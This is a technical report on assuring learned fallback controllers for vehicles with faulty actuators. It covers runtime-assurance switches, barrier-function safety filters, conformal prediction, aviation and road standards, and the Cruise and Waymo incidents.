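*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that a rule that lets the policy continue as long as the next second looks safe can switch to the backup too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 26 metres from a stationary obstacle. Its brakes are healthy and slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If the policy holds its speed, the car will still be 6 metres short of the obstacle one second later, so the rule lets the policy continue. The backup then takes over with 6 metres left, and the car hits the obstacle at about 17 metres per second.

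Looking two seconds ahead would solve the problem at this speed, but not above 32 metres per second, where the car's stopping distance is longer than the distance it travels in two seconds at that speed. A sound rule depends on what the backup can do. Miller and colleagues define a recoverable set as a set of safe states that the vehicle never leaves while the backup is in control. The switch lets the policy act only if its command keeps the vehicle in this set. A vehicle that starts in the set therefore stays there, whichever controller acts. For the car and a stationary obstacle, the set contains every state in which the gap is at least the stopping distance.

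This rule can be too cautious, because the set depends on the backup. If the backup can only brake, the switch will stop the policy from approaching an obstacle it could easily steer around. Miller and colleagues therefore trained the switch itself with RL, using a penalty for unsafe states too large for any other reward to offset. The trained switch often increased the use of the untrusted controller by more than 50% and stayed safe in all the reported tests, whereas switches that looked ahead sometimes did not. However, the safety theorem covers only an optimal switching policy, which training may not find.

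A learned switch is also another neural network for the assessor to verify. Lazarus and colleagues avoid this by training a linear rule, whose weights a person can inspect. Their reward deducts 1 point for leaving the safe region and a smaller amount, α, for opening the parachute. Without discounting, the best rule opens the parachute when the chance of leaving the safe region exceeds about α. At α = 0.1, the parachute would stay closed until that chance reached about 10%, so an assessor should treat α as a safety limit rather than a training setting.

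### Blocking or adjusting a command

Simplex temporarily replaces the policy altogether, while an action shield removes only the unsafe commands and lets the policy choose among the rest. Miller and colleagues explain that a command counts as safe if it leads to a state from which some way of driving can still avoid harm. Identifying safe commands in advance requires a model of the vehicle and can take a lot of computation. If engineers add the shield only after training, the policy may perform poorly with it, much as the CRRL driving policy did with recovery rules it had not trained with.

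A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a safety margin, m(x), that is zero or more in every safe state. (Most papers call it h, which here already stands for the share of braking that remains.) The vehicle's motion has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, and in every safe state there must be an available command u for which

L_f m(x) + L_g m(x) u ≥ −α(m(x))

The symbols have these meanings:

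- x is the vehicle's state, here its speed v and the gap d to the obstacle.
- u is the command, here a deceleration. It has to belong to U, the set of commands that the actuators can carry out, here 0 to 8 metres per second squared.
- f(x) describes how the state changes without a command, and g(x) how much each unit of command changes it.
- L_f m(x) is the rate at which the margin changes without a command, and L_g m(x) is how much each unit of command adds to that rate.
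- α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. It limits how fast the margin may shrink, and at a margin of zero it allows no shrinking at all. (It has nothing to do with the parachute cost.)

A safety filter then sends the actuators the command closest to the policy's choice that meets this condition:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² over all u in U that satisfy the condition

For the car with healthy brakes, the margin is the distance that would be left over if it braked fully now, m = d − v²/(2b), where b is 8 metres per second squared. The condition becomes

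−v + (v/b)u ≥ −α(m)

Suppose α(m) = 2m. At 20 metres per second with a 40-metre gap, the margin is 15 metres and the filter lets the policy hold its speed. At the same speed, the filter requires a deceleration of at least 4 metres per second squared when the gap is 30 metres, and the full 8 when it is 25 metres. The policy keeps some freedom until the margin reaches zero, and the filter may never need to correct a good policy.

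### A filter that assumes healthy brakes

If the brakes lose half their force, the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A filter that still assumes healthy brakes accepts the 40-metre gap, because it calculates a margin of 15 metres when the true margin is −10. Even if the car brakes fully at once, it reaches the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 4 × 40) ≈ 9 metres per second

or about 32 km/h. If it starts full braking only at 25 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. Recalculating many times a second doesn't help. Once the gap is down to 25 metres, the filter commands full braking, gets half of it and watches the margin shrink at 10 metres per second with nothing further to command.

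Replacing b with hb in the margin corrects the filter, which then starts braking before the gap falls to 50 metres. This works only if the filter receives a good estimate of h soon enough. At 20 metres per second, each second of delay in detecting the fault shortens the gap by 20 metres.

If the car is already 40 metres away when the fault begins, no command in U satisfies the condition, so even the corrected filter can't help. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that safety and actuator limits can conflict in this way, and calculate in advance where a filter will have a solution. Their method covers systems with linear equations of motion, but braking distance grows with the square of speed.

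In practice, filters handle actuator limits less carefully than the definition in *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025), which includes them. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) leave the limits out and tune their controllers to keep commands reasonable in simulation. They say that the simple remedies of capping the command or relaxing the safety condition both lose the formal guarantee. An assessor should therefore check whether the guarantee was proved with actuator limits included, and whether those were the limits of the faulty vehicle.

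When a filter finds no solution, the system also has to identify the cause, because the response depends on it. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) distinguishes a lack of control authority from a numerical failure in the software. After a numerical failure, a second calculation may find a safe command. If the car lacks control authority, for example because its brakes are too weak, it needs a different manoeuvre, such as a lane change.

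A filter can also enforce its limit but cause problems elsewhere in the system. In a flight-control example in *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026), a filter kept the pitch rate within bounds, but the system had no gain or phase margins while the filter was active. These margins measure how much an actuator's strength and delay can change before the system becomes unstable. Many faults change these properties, so testers should inject faults while the filter is overriding the policy. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) gives an example of a filter that lets another part of the system's state grow without bound.

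### A barrier filter on a fighter jet

The most impressive physical test of a barrier filter took place on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Between 9 and 20 September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew it with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Their filter simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the jet's current state and finds the smallest margin along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

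u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup, with λ = exp(−β max(0, m))

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally, but it reaches 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. β sets how early the blending begins.

The jet passed all 14 test points over five flights. The pilot repeatedly tried to break through an altitude floor and ceiling, cross a boundary on the map and exceed 4 g. The filter kept the jet inside the altitude and boundary limits. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the filter limited only the command, and the jet responded in a more complicated way than the filter's model predicted. Near the altitude limits, the jet also bobbed gently as the pilot pushed against the filter.

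If the 14 test points had been a random sample, which they weren't, passing all of them would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 19%. The stronger evidence is that a pilot tried to defeat the filter and could not. That pilot is a reasonable stand-in for a bad policy, but an RL policy can change its command many times a second in patterns that no pilot would produce.

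The flights also included no component faults. The filter's model treats the jet as a point, leaves out wind, and uses a simple delay between command and response. The guarantee also assumes the backup turn works. If the ailerons had lost most of their effect, the simulated turn would have been tighter than the real one, and the filter would have let the jet fly too close to the boundary. The small g-force overshoot came from the same kind of mismatch between model and aircraft, though the aircraft was healthy.

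*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to combining faults with a learned controller. Its Simplex design kept a mobile robot safe under injected faults, and also when the main controller had learned by imitating examples. The design can choose between several backup controllers according to the situation, which would suit a vehicle that may lose any one of its actuators. Its main limit is how accurately engineers can identify where each backup is safe. If they certify too small a region, the backup takes over unnecessarily.

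### When one fault defeats every layer

A monitor and a backup add less safety if they can fail from the same cause as the policy. If the policy fails in 1 of 1,000 brake faults and the protection independently fails in 1 of 1,000, both fail in 1 of 1,000,000. But if 5% of the policy's failures have a cause that also disables the protection, both fail in at least 1 of 20,000, or at least 50 times as often.

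An error in the brake estimate can make the policy, the monitor and the backup fail together. If the estimate indicates healthy brakes when half the braking force has been lost, the policy brakes too late, the monitor approves, and the backup underestimates the distance needed to stop. Because all three rely on the same estimate, the assessor cannot treat their agreement as evidence that the decision is safe.

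Hobbs and colleagues' plan for testing an RL autopilot has a similar weak point. The learned controller, the safety filter, a separate monitor of the aircraft's limits and the human pilot all receive the same position reports. A loss of GPS could affect all of them, and the hazard analysis lists it as a common cause. The planned defences include checking each report for plausibility before using it. The safety pilot can also look out of the window, but a Level 4 car needs another sensor for that check.

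Running identical copies of a component protects against random hardware failures but not against a mistake in its design. GURU cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by every copy. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about learned components and favours using different algorithms or types of sensor. For brakes, a pressure sensor would detect a leaking line but miss worn pads, while an accelerometer would detect both, though only once the car brakes. A monitor that uses both sensors can detect faults that a policy using only one would miss.

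A backup with its own sensors may still rely on the same brakes as the policy. In an electric car, the drive motor can also slow the wheels. If a fault limits the brakes to 4 metres per second squared and the motor adds 2, the car stops from 20 metres per second in 33 metres, within a 40-metre gap. An assessor should trace every sensor, computer, power supply and actuator that the backup needs and mark those that the policy also uses.

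### Predicting what the damaged vehicle can do

A car with a known weak actuator still needs a way to determine which manoeuvres it can perform. In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how far a vehicle would stray from its planned path. They simulated a research vehicle whose four wheels can steer, drive and brake independently. The data came from 33,300 runs at 30 to 50 km/h on 222 stretches of road in Braunschweig, with randomly degraded actuators in 90% of the runs.

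In one example, a car with badly weakened steering must change lanes at 50 km/h to avoid a parked vehicle. For a lane change with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the network predicts that the car will stray by at most 0.56 metres, and the car actually strays by 0.35 metres. For a sharper change at 4.5 metres per second squared, the prediction is 0.87 metres. The car has only 0.75 metres of room beside it, so the planner rejects the manoeuvre. If the planner rejects every manoeuvre, the car stops in its lane. The predictor checks only the path, so its predictions don't show whether the brakes are good enough for that stop.

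The limits on these predictions come from conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to set an interval. Reuter and colleagues set aside 4,000 runs that the network had not trained on and measured how far each true result fell outside the network's initial interval. To cover 90% of new cases, the method widens every interval by the 3,601st smallest of these errors. The error on a new case from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so the true result has at least a 90% chance of falling inside the widened interval. This guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but the intervals will then be wide.

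The guarantee holds on average over all cases, so it can fail for a particular group of them. *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier version of the predictor that did not address this. The new version widens the intervals separately for straighter and more curved roads. The table gives the percentage of test runs that fell inside their intervals, with a target of 90%.

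| Method | All roads | Straighter roads | More curved roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adjustment for all roads | 90.8 | 94.3 | 84.8 |
| Separate adjustments | 90.6 | 90.5 | 90.8 |

With a single adjustment, the predictor met its overall target while missing more than 15% of cases on curved roads, where straying matters most. The same could happen with a rare fault. If it affects one manoeuvre in 1,000 and the prediction is wrong every time, overall coverage falls by only about 0.1 percentage points. Separate adjustments for each fault would expose this, but guaranteeing at most one miss in 1,000 requires at least 999 set-aside runs for each fault.

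The guarantee does not cover a new fault, because runs with that fault do not come from the same source as the set-aside runs. Suppose the set-aside runs include weakened steering but not a wheel stuck at an angle. The method will still produce an interval for the stuck wheel, and it may look as precise as any other, but its 90% coverage is no longer guaranteed. Reuter and colleagues make no claims about such cases, or about physical vehicles until someone tests the predictor on one. An assessor should also ask whether the test runs used roads that the network had trained on, since each stretch of road supplied 150 runs.

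### Noticing a doubtful diagnosis or an unfamiliar input

Conformal methods can also test whether a fault diagnosis can be trusted. Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, simulated an underwater vehicle with six thrusters. One network compares the commands with the thrusters' speeds and estimates which thruster is weak and by how much. An assurance monitor then calculates a p-value for each possible diagnosis. The p-value is the share of set-aside examples that looked at least as unusual as the current case would if that diagnosis were right. A diagnosis is more trustworthy if its p-value is high and the others are low.

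The paper reports that the monitor raised recall from 84.05% to 98.37% while rejecting 12.54% of the network's outputs. The two recall figures probably measure different things. The published numbers are consistent if the monitor accepted 98.37% of the correct diagnoses. In that case, about 94.5% of accepted diagnoses were right, compared with 84.05% without the monitor, but about one accepted diagnosis in 18 was still wrong.

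When a thruster weakened, 27 of 60 missions failed if the vehicle did nothing, compared with six if it acted on the diagnosis and rebalanced its thrusters. All six apparently involved a badly weakened rear thruster. The vehicle took 2.4 seconds on average to respond, which is quick enough underwater, but a car at 20 metres per second would travel 48 metres in that time, nearly the whole distance it needs to stop with half its braking force.

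If the monitor rejects a diagnosis, the underwater vehicle treats its thrusters as healthy. This default is dangerous for a car, because a confusing new fault would leave it driving normally. But if a car's monitor rejected one output in eight, as this one did, and the car made an emergency stop each time, it would hardly move. A better response is to leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead and brake lightly to get more evidence.

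As sonar images become less like the training data, the underwater vehicle first slows down and then stops using them to locate the pipe it is following. A similar check could make a car slow down when fog or a damaged camera produces images unlike those in training.

Such a check can miss the brake fault because the speed, gap and view can all look normal. To catch the fault, the detector has to compare commands with their results, as HealthNet does.

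False alarms set another limit. If the detector flags the most unusual 1% of inputs and checks ten times a second, it will raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average, even when nothing has changed. Reducing this to one false alarm per 1,000 hours would mean flagging one check in 36 million, and no developer has enough examples to set that threshold directly. Practical detectors therefore need to combine evidence over time, which delays the warning. The assessor has to judge whether the delay is acceptable given how far the car travels before the warning comes.

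### How much the policy still matters

Some researchers argue that good protection makes the quality of the policy irrelevant to safety. Lazarus and colleagues write that it lets engineers "bypass formal verification" of the main controller. Singletary and colleagues say that with their filter, developers can deploy new algorithms "without additional safety risks". This argument has considerable merit. A proof of the filter, like Fulton and Platzer's, still holds after the policy is retrained, and a drone's parachute still works after any of its motors fails.

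After a fault, a car may have no safe backup action. Hobbs and colleagues require a filter to send an error signal when it can't produce a safe command, which hands control of the aircraft to the human pilot. A driverless car would have no driver to take over.

The policy also determines how often the car needs its backup manoeuvre. Suppose that manoeuvre causes an accident once in 1,000 uses. A policy that triggers it every hour would then lead to an accident about every 1,000 hours, while one that triggers it every 1,000 hours would lead to an accident about every million hours.

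A collision filter also doesn't choose a good place to stop. It can approve every command on the way into a tunnel with no shoulder, since none of them causes a collision, but the car can then stop only in a live traffic lane. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tries to address this problem by checking whether a high-level command leaves the rest of the mission possible. A car could use a similar check to keep at least one good stopping place within reach, but someone would have to define what counts as good.

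The claim that the policy doesn't matter is therefore right only for the hazards the filter covers, and only where the backup still works after the fault. How often the backup still works depends on how the car was driving before the fault. If at most one serious brake fault in 1,000 may cause harm, as in the testing example, the car can spend no more than 0.1% of its time in situations that weak brakes would make unrecoverable. This assumes that the fault is equally likely at any moment and that everything else works perfectly. A policy that keeps long gaps might meet this limit, while one that follows closely would not, even if a filter that assumes healthy brakes approved every command from both.

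A filter could enforce the longer gaps too, but the car would then drive more slowly and cautiously every day. Developers can measure this trade-off before any fault occurs by simulating a loss of half the braking force at each moment of recorded drives and counting how often the backup has no safe action left.

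## Getting approval, and learning from incidents on the road

A manufacturer with good tests, proofs and runtime protection still has to satisfy the authorities that control access to roads or airspace. As of December 2026, there is no ready-made approval route for a learned fallback policy. Aviation bodies have left RL to later documents. Road rules mostly let the manufacturer choose the method, but it must then argue that the result is safe.

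### Aircraft

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a proposal it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. It is still a proposal, so nobody has to comply with it. It covers supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, RL will follow in a later extension, and a second proposal was due in 2026 to add the general specifications to the rules for particular parts of aviation. The second proposal was not among the recent work that EASA (2026) listed in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities.

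RL appears in the latest draft of EASA's concept paper on AI, which was released in June for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft also deals with "advanced automation", in which the responsible person may be remote or absent, a situation close to that of a drone choosing where to land after a motor fails. Because the document is draft guidance, an applicant can use it to prepare for talks with EASA but cannot obtain approval just by following it.

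The industry standard, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is also unfinished. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies writing the standard, the first issue covers only models that learned from labelled data and no longer change. Aviation ranks functions by development assurance level, which according to The Air Current runs from A, where an error could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The first issue allows these models only in functions at level C or below. A controller that keeps a jet flying with a jammed rudder would probably need level A, so the first issue would exclude it even if it had learned from labelled data.

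The two bodies had aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The page also lists a separate report, due on 30 June 2027, on what the standard lacks for RL.

A developer might try to get around the exclusion of RL by using supervised learning to train a model to copy a policy that was itself learned by RL. The transformer that flew the damaged drone in Giral and colleagues' experiment was trained this way. Its training labels were only as good as the teacher policy's decisions, so an assessor who accepted the labels as correct would skip the difficult part, which is checking those decisions.

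An applicant who cannot wait has to agree with the authority on how to show compliance for one aircraft. Conventional standards call for engineers to trace source code back to a functional requirement, but SAE International and EUROCAE note in a presentation that nobody can do this directly for a machine-learned design. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report published in the US transport department's repository in June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Runtime assurance probably gives an applicant the best chance of approval, because most of the safety argument can then rest on a conventional monitor and backup.

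### What the voluntary road standards ask

Five documents matter most for a road vehicle, and none of them is law in itself. A customer can require them in a contract, and a court may treat them as a measure of good practice.

ISO 26262, which deals with faults, requires engineers to define a safe state for each hazard and to reach it within the fault-tolerant time interval, the time between a fault and the harm it would cause if nothing intervened. For the motorway car, that interval depends on the traffic. It could be many minutes on an empty road, but with a queue 200 metres ahead, the car has 2.7 seconds before it must be braking fully.

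ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that occurs when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate. Under it, developers look for the conditions that trigger such harm and try to reduce the number of dangerous situations they don't yet know about. A policy that drives round a red light falls under this standard. A policy that responds badly to weak brakes also falls under the standard for faults, since the weak brakes are a fault and the bad response is a design flaw. If separate teams handle the two standards, each may assume that the other is testing the fallback.

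ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends these two standards to AI components. It covers their safety requirements, data, testing, assurance argument and monitoring in service. Much of its data guidance concerns datasets. AMLAS-RL, from Imrie and colleagues, is one way to cover a policy that learns in a simulator instead. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and testing of the whole automated driving system, including how it reaches a minimal risk condition.

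UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for a vehicle with no human driver. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard lists topics that the case must address, including machine learning and degraded operation, but sets no pass mark for driving performance.

| Document | A question it raises about the learned fallback |
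|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Does the car reach a safe state in time after each fault? |
| ISO 21448 | Which situations make the policy choose badly when it works as designed? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Did training cover those faults and situations, and what shows it? |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Does the whole vehicle reach a suitable minimal risk condition? |
| UL 4600 | Does the complete argument hold, and what would show that it no longer does? |

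A developer could follow all five and still not have permission to drive. None of the five rules out RL, so an assessor cannot reject a policy just because it was trained with RL.

### What the law requires

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are in two texts, each under a separate treaty. The UN Regulation is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Under its treaty, it takes effect no sooner than six months after the UN notifies the member countries, so it cannot bind anyone before late December 2026. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and becomes law in a country only when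 that country adopts it.

According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service reports than on pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also says there is no single performance threshold. A manufacturer may therefore use RL if it can defend the result in its safety case, but two national authorities could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not the final validation of the technology. Late amendments, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, changed the requirements for fallback and data recording, so anyone who drafted a safety case from an earlier version should check it against the adopted one.

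In the EU, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 already lets authorities approve fully automated vehicles in small series. It is binding, and it covers the minimal risk manoeuvre.

The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act afterwards if a defect appears. In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described plans for rules on how driverless vehicles behave. The agency will first ask for comments on a list of "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). It hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Morrison wants objective standards so that manufacturers can be certain whether their vehicles comply.

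Manufacturers would welcome that certainty, but if NHTSA published exact fault scenarios, a developer could train a policy on them. The agency could avoid this by publishing only the ranges, such as brakes at 30% to 100% of their force and gaps of 20 to 200 metres, and drawing the actual tests from them in secret.

NHTSA has also proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles while keeping its braking performance requirements. Without a pedal, passengers could not brake manually if the learned policy failed to brake.

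State permits can be stricter. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes tighter criteria for safety readiness, standards for remote operations staff and broader duties to report data. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and any car already inside has to leave. A fallback policy must therefore also handle a car with a fault inside a closed area, which must either stop where it is not allowed to be or drive on when it should not.

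### Cruise: a fallback manoeuvre that caused harm

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose *Report to the Boards of Directors of Cruise LLC* (2024) includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The driving system had classified the impact as a side collision and pulled out of traffic in response. It had also lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were visible to one of its cameras. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without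 checking.

The dragging is relevant here because it resulted from a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk, although the investigation did not trace it to a broken component or to RL. For the motorway car, the shoulder was usually a better place to stop than a live lane, assuming the car could move without hurting anyone. After a collision, moving may be the most dangerous option.

Suppose, for a rough calculation, that staying in the lane adds a 0.5% risk of a second crash about as harmful as dragging a person. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that somebody is trapped is below 0.5%. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and lost sight of her cannot be that confident. The requirement could be: "After any collision that may have involved a person, the car shall stay still until someone has confirmed that nobody is under or against it." A remote operator with a camera view could sometimes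 confirm this, but could not help with a queue 200 metres ahead, where the car must brake within seconds.

An RL policy could easily learn the wrong response to a collision. If the simulator removes pedestrians once a car has hit them, or never places one under a car, training will only reward pulling over. The developer has to simulate a person trapped under the car, hide that person from the policy's sensors in some runs, and keep penalizing harm after the first impact.

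Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023. It estimated that, without new software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would be unlikely to reveal a flaw that rare. To find it, testers would have had to start with the collision and vary what happened next.

The company's dealings with regulators made matters worse. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not describe it aloud in meetings with officials. They relied instead on a video, which poor internet connections interrupted. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman draws lessons about openness and technical lessons about tracking people who disappear from view. Both matter for assurance, because a regulator who sees only the first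 stop would conclude that the fallback had worked.

### Waymo: a fix that had to be shown to work

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. In 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. The dates up to June come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) covers the return of passenger trips, and the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) covers the events of November.

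| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | One car, then five, drive past ramp-closure signs into work zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software on all affected driverless cars |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 29 July | Passengers in Phoenix can take freeway routes again |
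| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic in San Francisco |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |

The DMV said it imposed the ban because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. It called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers, vehicles and equipment were present. Its spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the November incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incidents of 18 May. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

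Waymo replied that the construction-zone entries on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance, and said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo will continue to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

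Nobody has reported a component fault in these cars, and neither Waymo nor a regulator has attributed the entries to RL. The entries are evidence about how a company finds a dangerous behaviour, fixes it and shows that the fix works. The developer of an RL fallback would have to do the same.

According to the NHTSA recall report, the cars put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, did not recognise the work zone, or both. Each cause calls for a different test. If the car fails to recognise cones, the developer needs more examples of work zones. If it recognises them but ranks another hazard higher, the developer has to examine how the system weighs hazards. The update addressed both causes and also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a work zone.

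That last change is a fallback response to leaving the ODD. Like the brake-fault fallback, it starts only if the car detects the problem, so it won't slow a car that has mistaken a closed lane for an open one.

The update could also affect a fallback policy that nobody meant to change. Suppose the motorway car has weak brakes, a queue ahead and a coned-off lane beside it. Before the update, it might have steered between the cones. Afterwards, it might stay in its lane and hit the queue because construction zones rank higher. The better choice depends on whether people are working behind the cones. A developer who changes one priority should therefore rerun the fault tests along with the construction-zone tests.

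How long would the cars have needed to drive without an incident to show that the fix worked? Riders had been able to use freeways since November 2025, and the recall report names three dates with entries before the May halt, or about one every two months. Between 25 June and 5 November, about 4.4 months passed without a publicly reported entry. If the fix had done nothing and incidents had continued at random at the old rate, a clean period that long would still have had a chance of about 11%:

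e^(−4.4/2) ≈ 0.11

Waymo would have needed six months to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and longer if its cars drove fewer freeway miles after the gradual restart. Counting dates is fairer than counting cars, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. The 16 entries across these four dates are therefore closer to four independent events than to 16.

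Waiting is therefore a weak and dangerous way to check a fix. A developer can replay the recorded entries with the new software, then test it on closures that the engineers who wrote the fix have never seen, with cones missing, signs knocked over and lanes closed at night. It can also build some of these closures on a test track. The regulator could choose some of the closures, and the results would be available before the cars return. Waymo may have done much of this, but the recall report describes the changes to the software and not the tests behind them.

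### What good crash rates can and cannot establish

Waymo has published more safety evidence than any other operator. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, figures that Potter repeats. In *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks for the same cities and found large reductions in several types of crash. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than expected for human drivers. Insurance claims depend partly on who was liable, and using them helps address the objection that police reports miss many minor crashes.

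Together with the independent study of about 50 million miles, this is strong evidence that the cars crash less often than human drivers in the places where the cars were driving. An assessor would be seriously mistaken to ignore it because of a few alarming videos.

Koopman points out that deaths are so rare that even Waymo's total mileage supports only weak conclusions about them. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and William Widen also argue that fewer crashes overall would not make a vehicle acceptably safe if it drove negligently in some situations or shifted risk onto vulnerable people. Road workers, for example, gain little from safer city driving if the cars sometimes enter the lanes where they work.

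The arithmetic supports this criticism. At the independent study's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, 271 million miles would include about 350 crashes. If each of the 16 freeway entries had a 1% chance of injuring a worker, they would add an expected 0.16 crashes, or less than 0.05% of the total. The average would barely change, yet a 1% chance of hitting a worker each time a car enters a closure is unacceptable. The published comparisons also mostly cover city streets. Kusano and colleagues left freeways out, so the DMV could not have used their results to judge the risk in freeway construction zones.

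Other recalls fit this pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that could detect a flooded, possibly impassable lane on a higher-speed road and slow down but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while it was still signalling them to wait. Each of these conditions makes up a tiny share of all driving, and component faults make up even less.

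The averages still matter to a decision about deployment. If a fleet prevents many injuries in ordinary driving, keeping all of it off the road because of one rare flaw could cause more harm than it avoids. The DMV's order reflects this by barring Waymo from freeways but letting its cars continue on other streets. A regulator could likewise limit the roads, speeds or weather in which a car may depend on a learned fallback.

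### Monitoring, reporting and updates after release

Approval rests on predictions about how often faults arise, how well the car detects them and how the policy responds. The manufacturer can check these predictions after release. EASA's September paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage degraded performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour in service. UL 4600 makes this practical with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold that, if crossed, would show the claim to be false.

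The indicators for the brake fault might look like this. The thresholds come from the earlier examples where possible, and the others are illustrative.

| Claim | What the manufacturer measures | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Serious brake faults arise once in 100,000 hours | Faults in workshop and breakdown records | Recalculate how reliable the policy must be, and test it again |
| The estimator overstates braking force by at most 0.05 | The estimate against the next hard stop or workshop test | Enforce longer gaps until a new estimator is ready |
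| False alarms occur at most once in 1,000 hours | Fallback manoeuvres in cars that turn out to be healthy | Fix the detector before adding vehicles |
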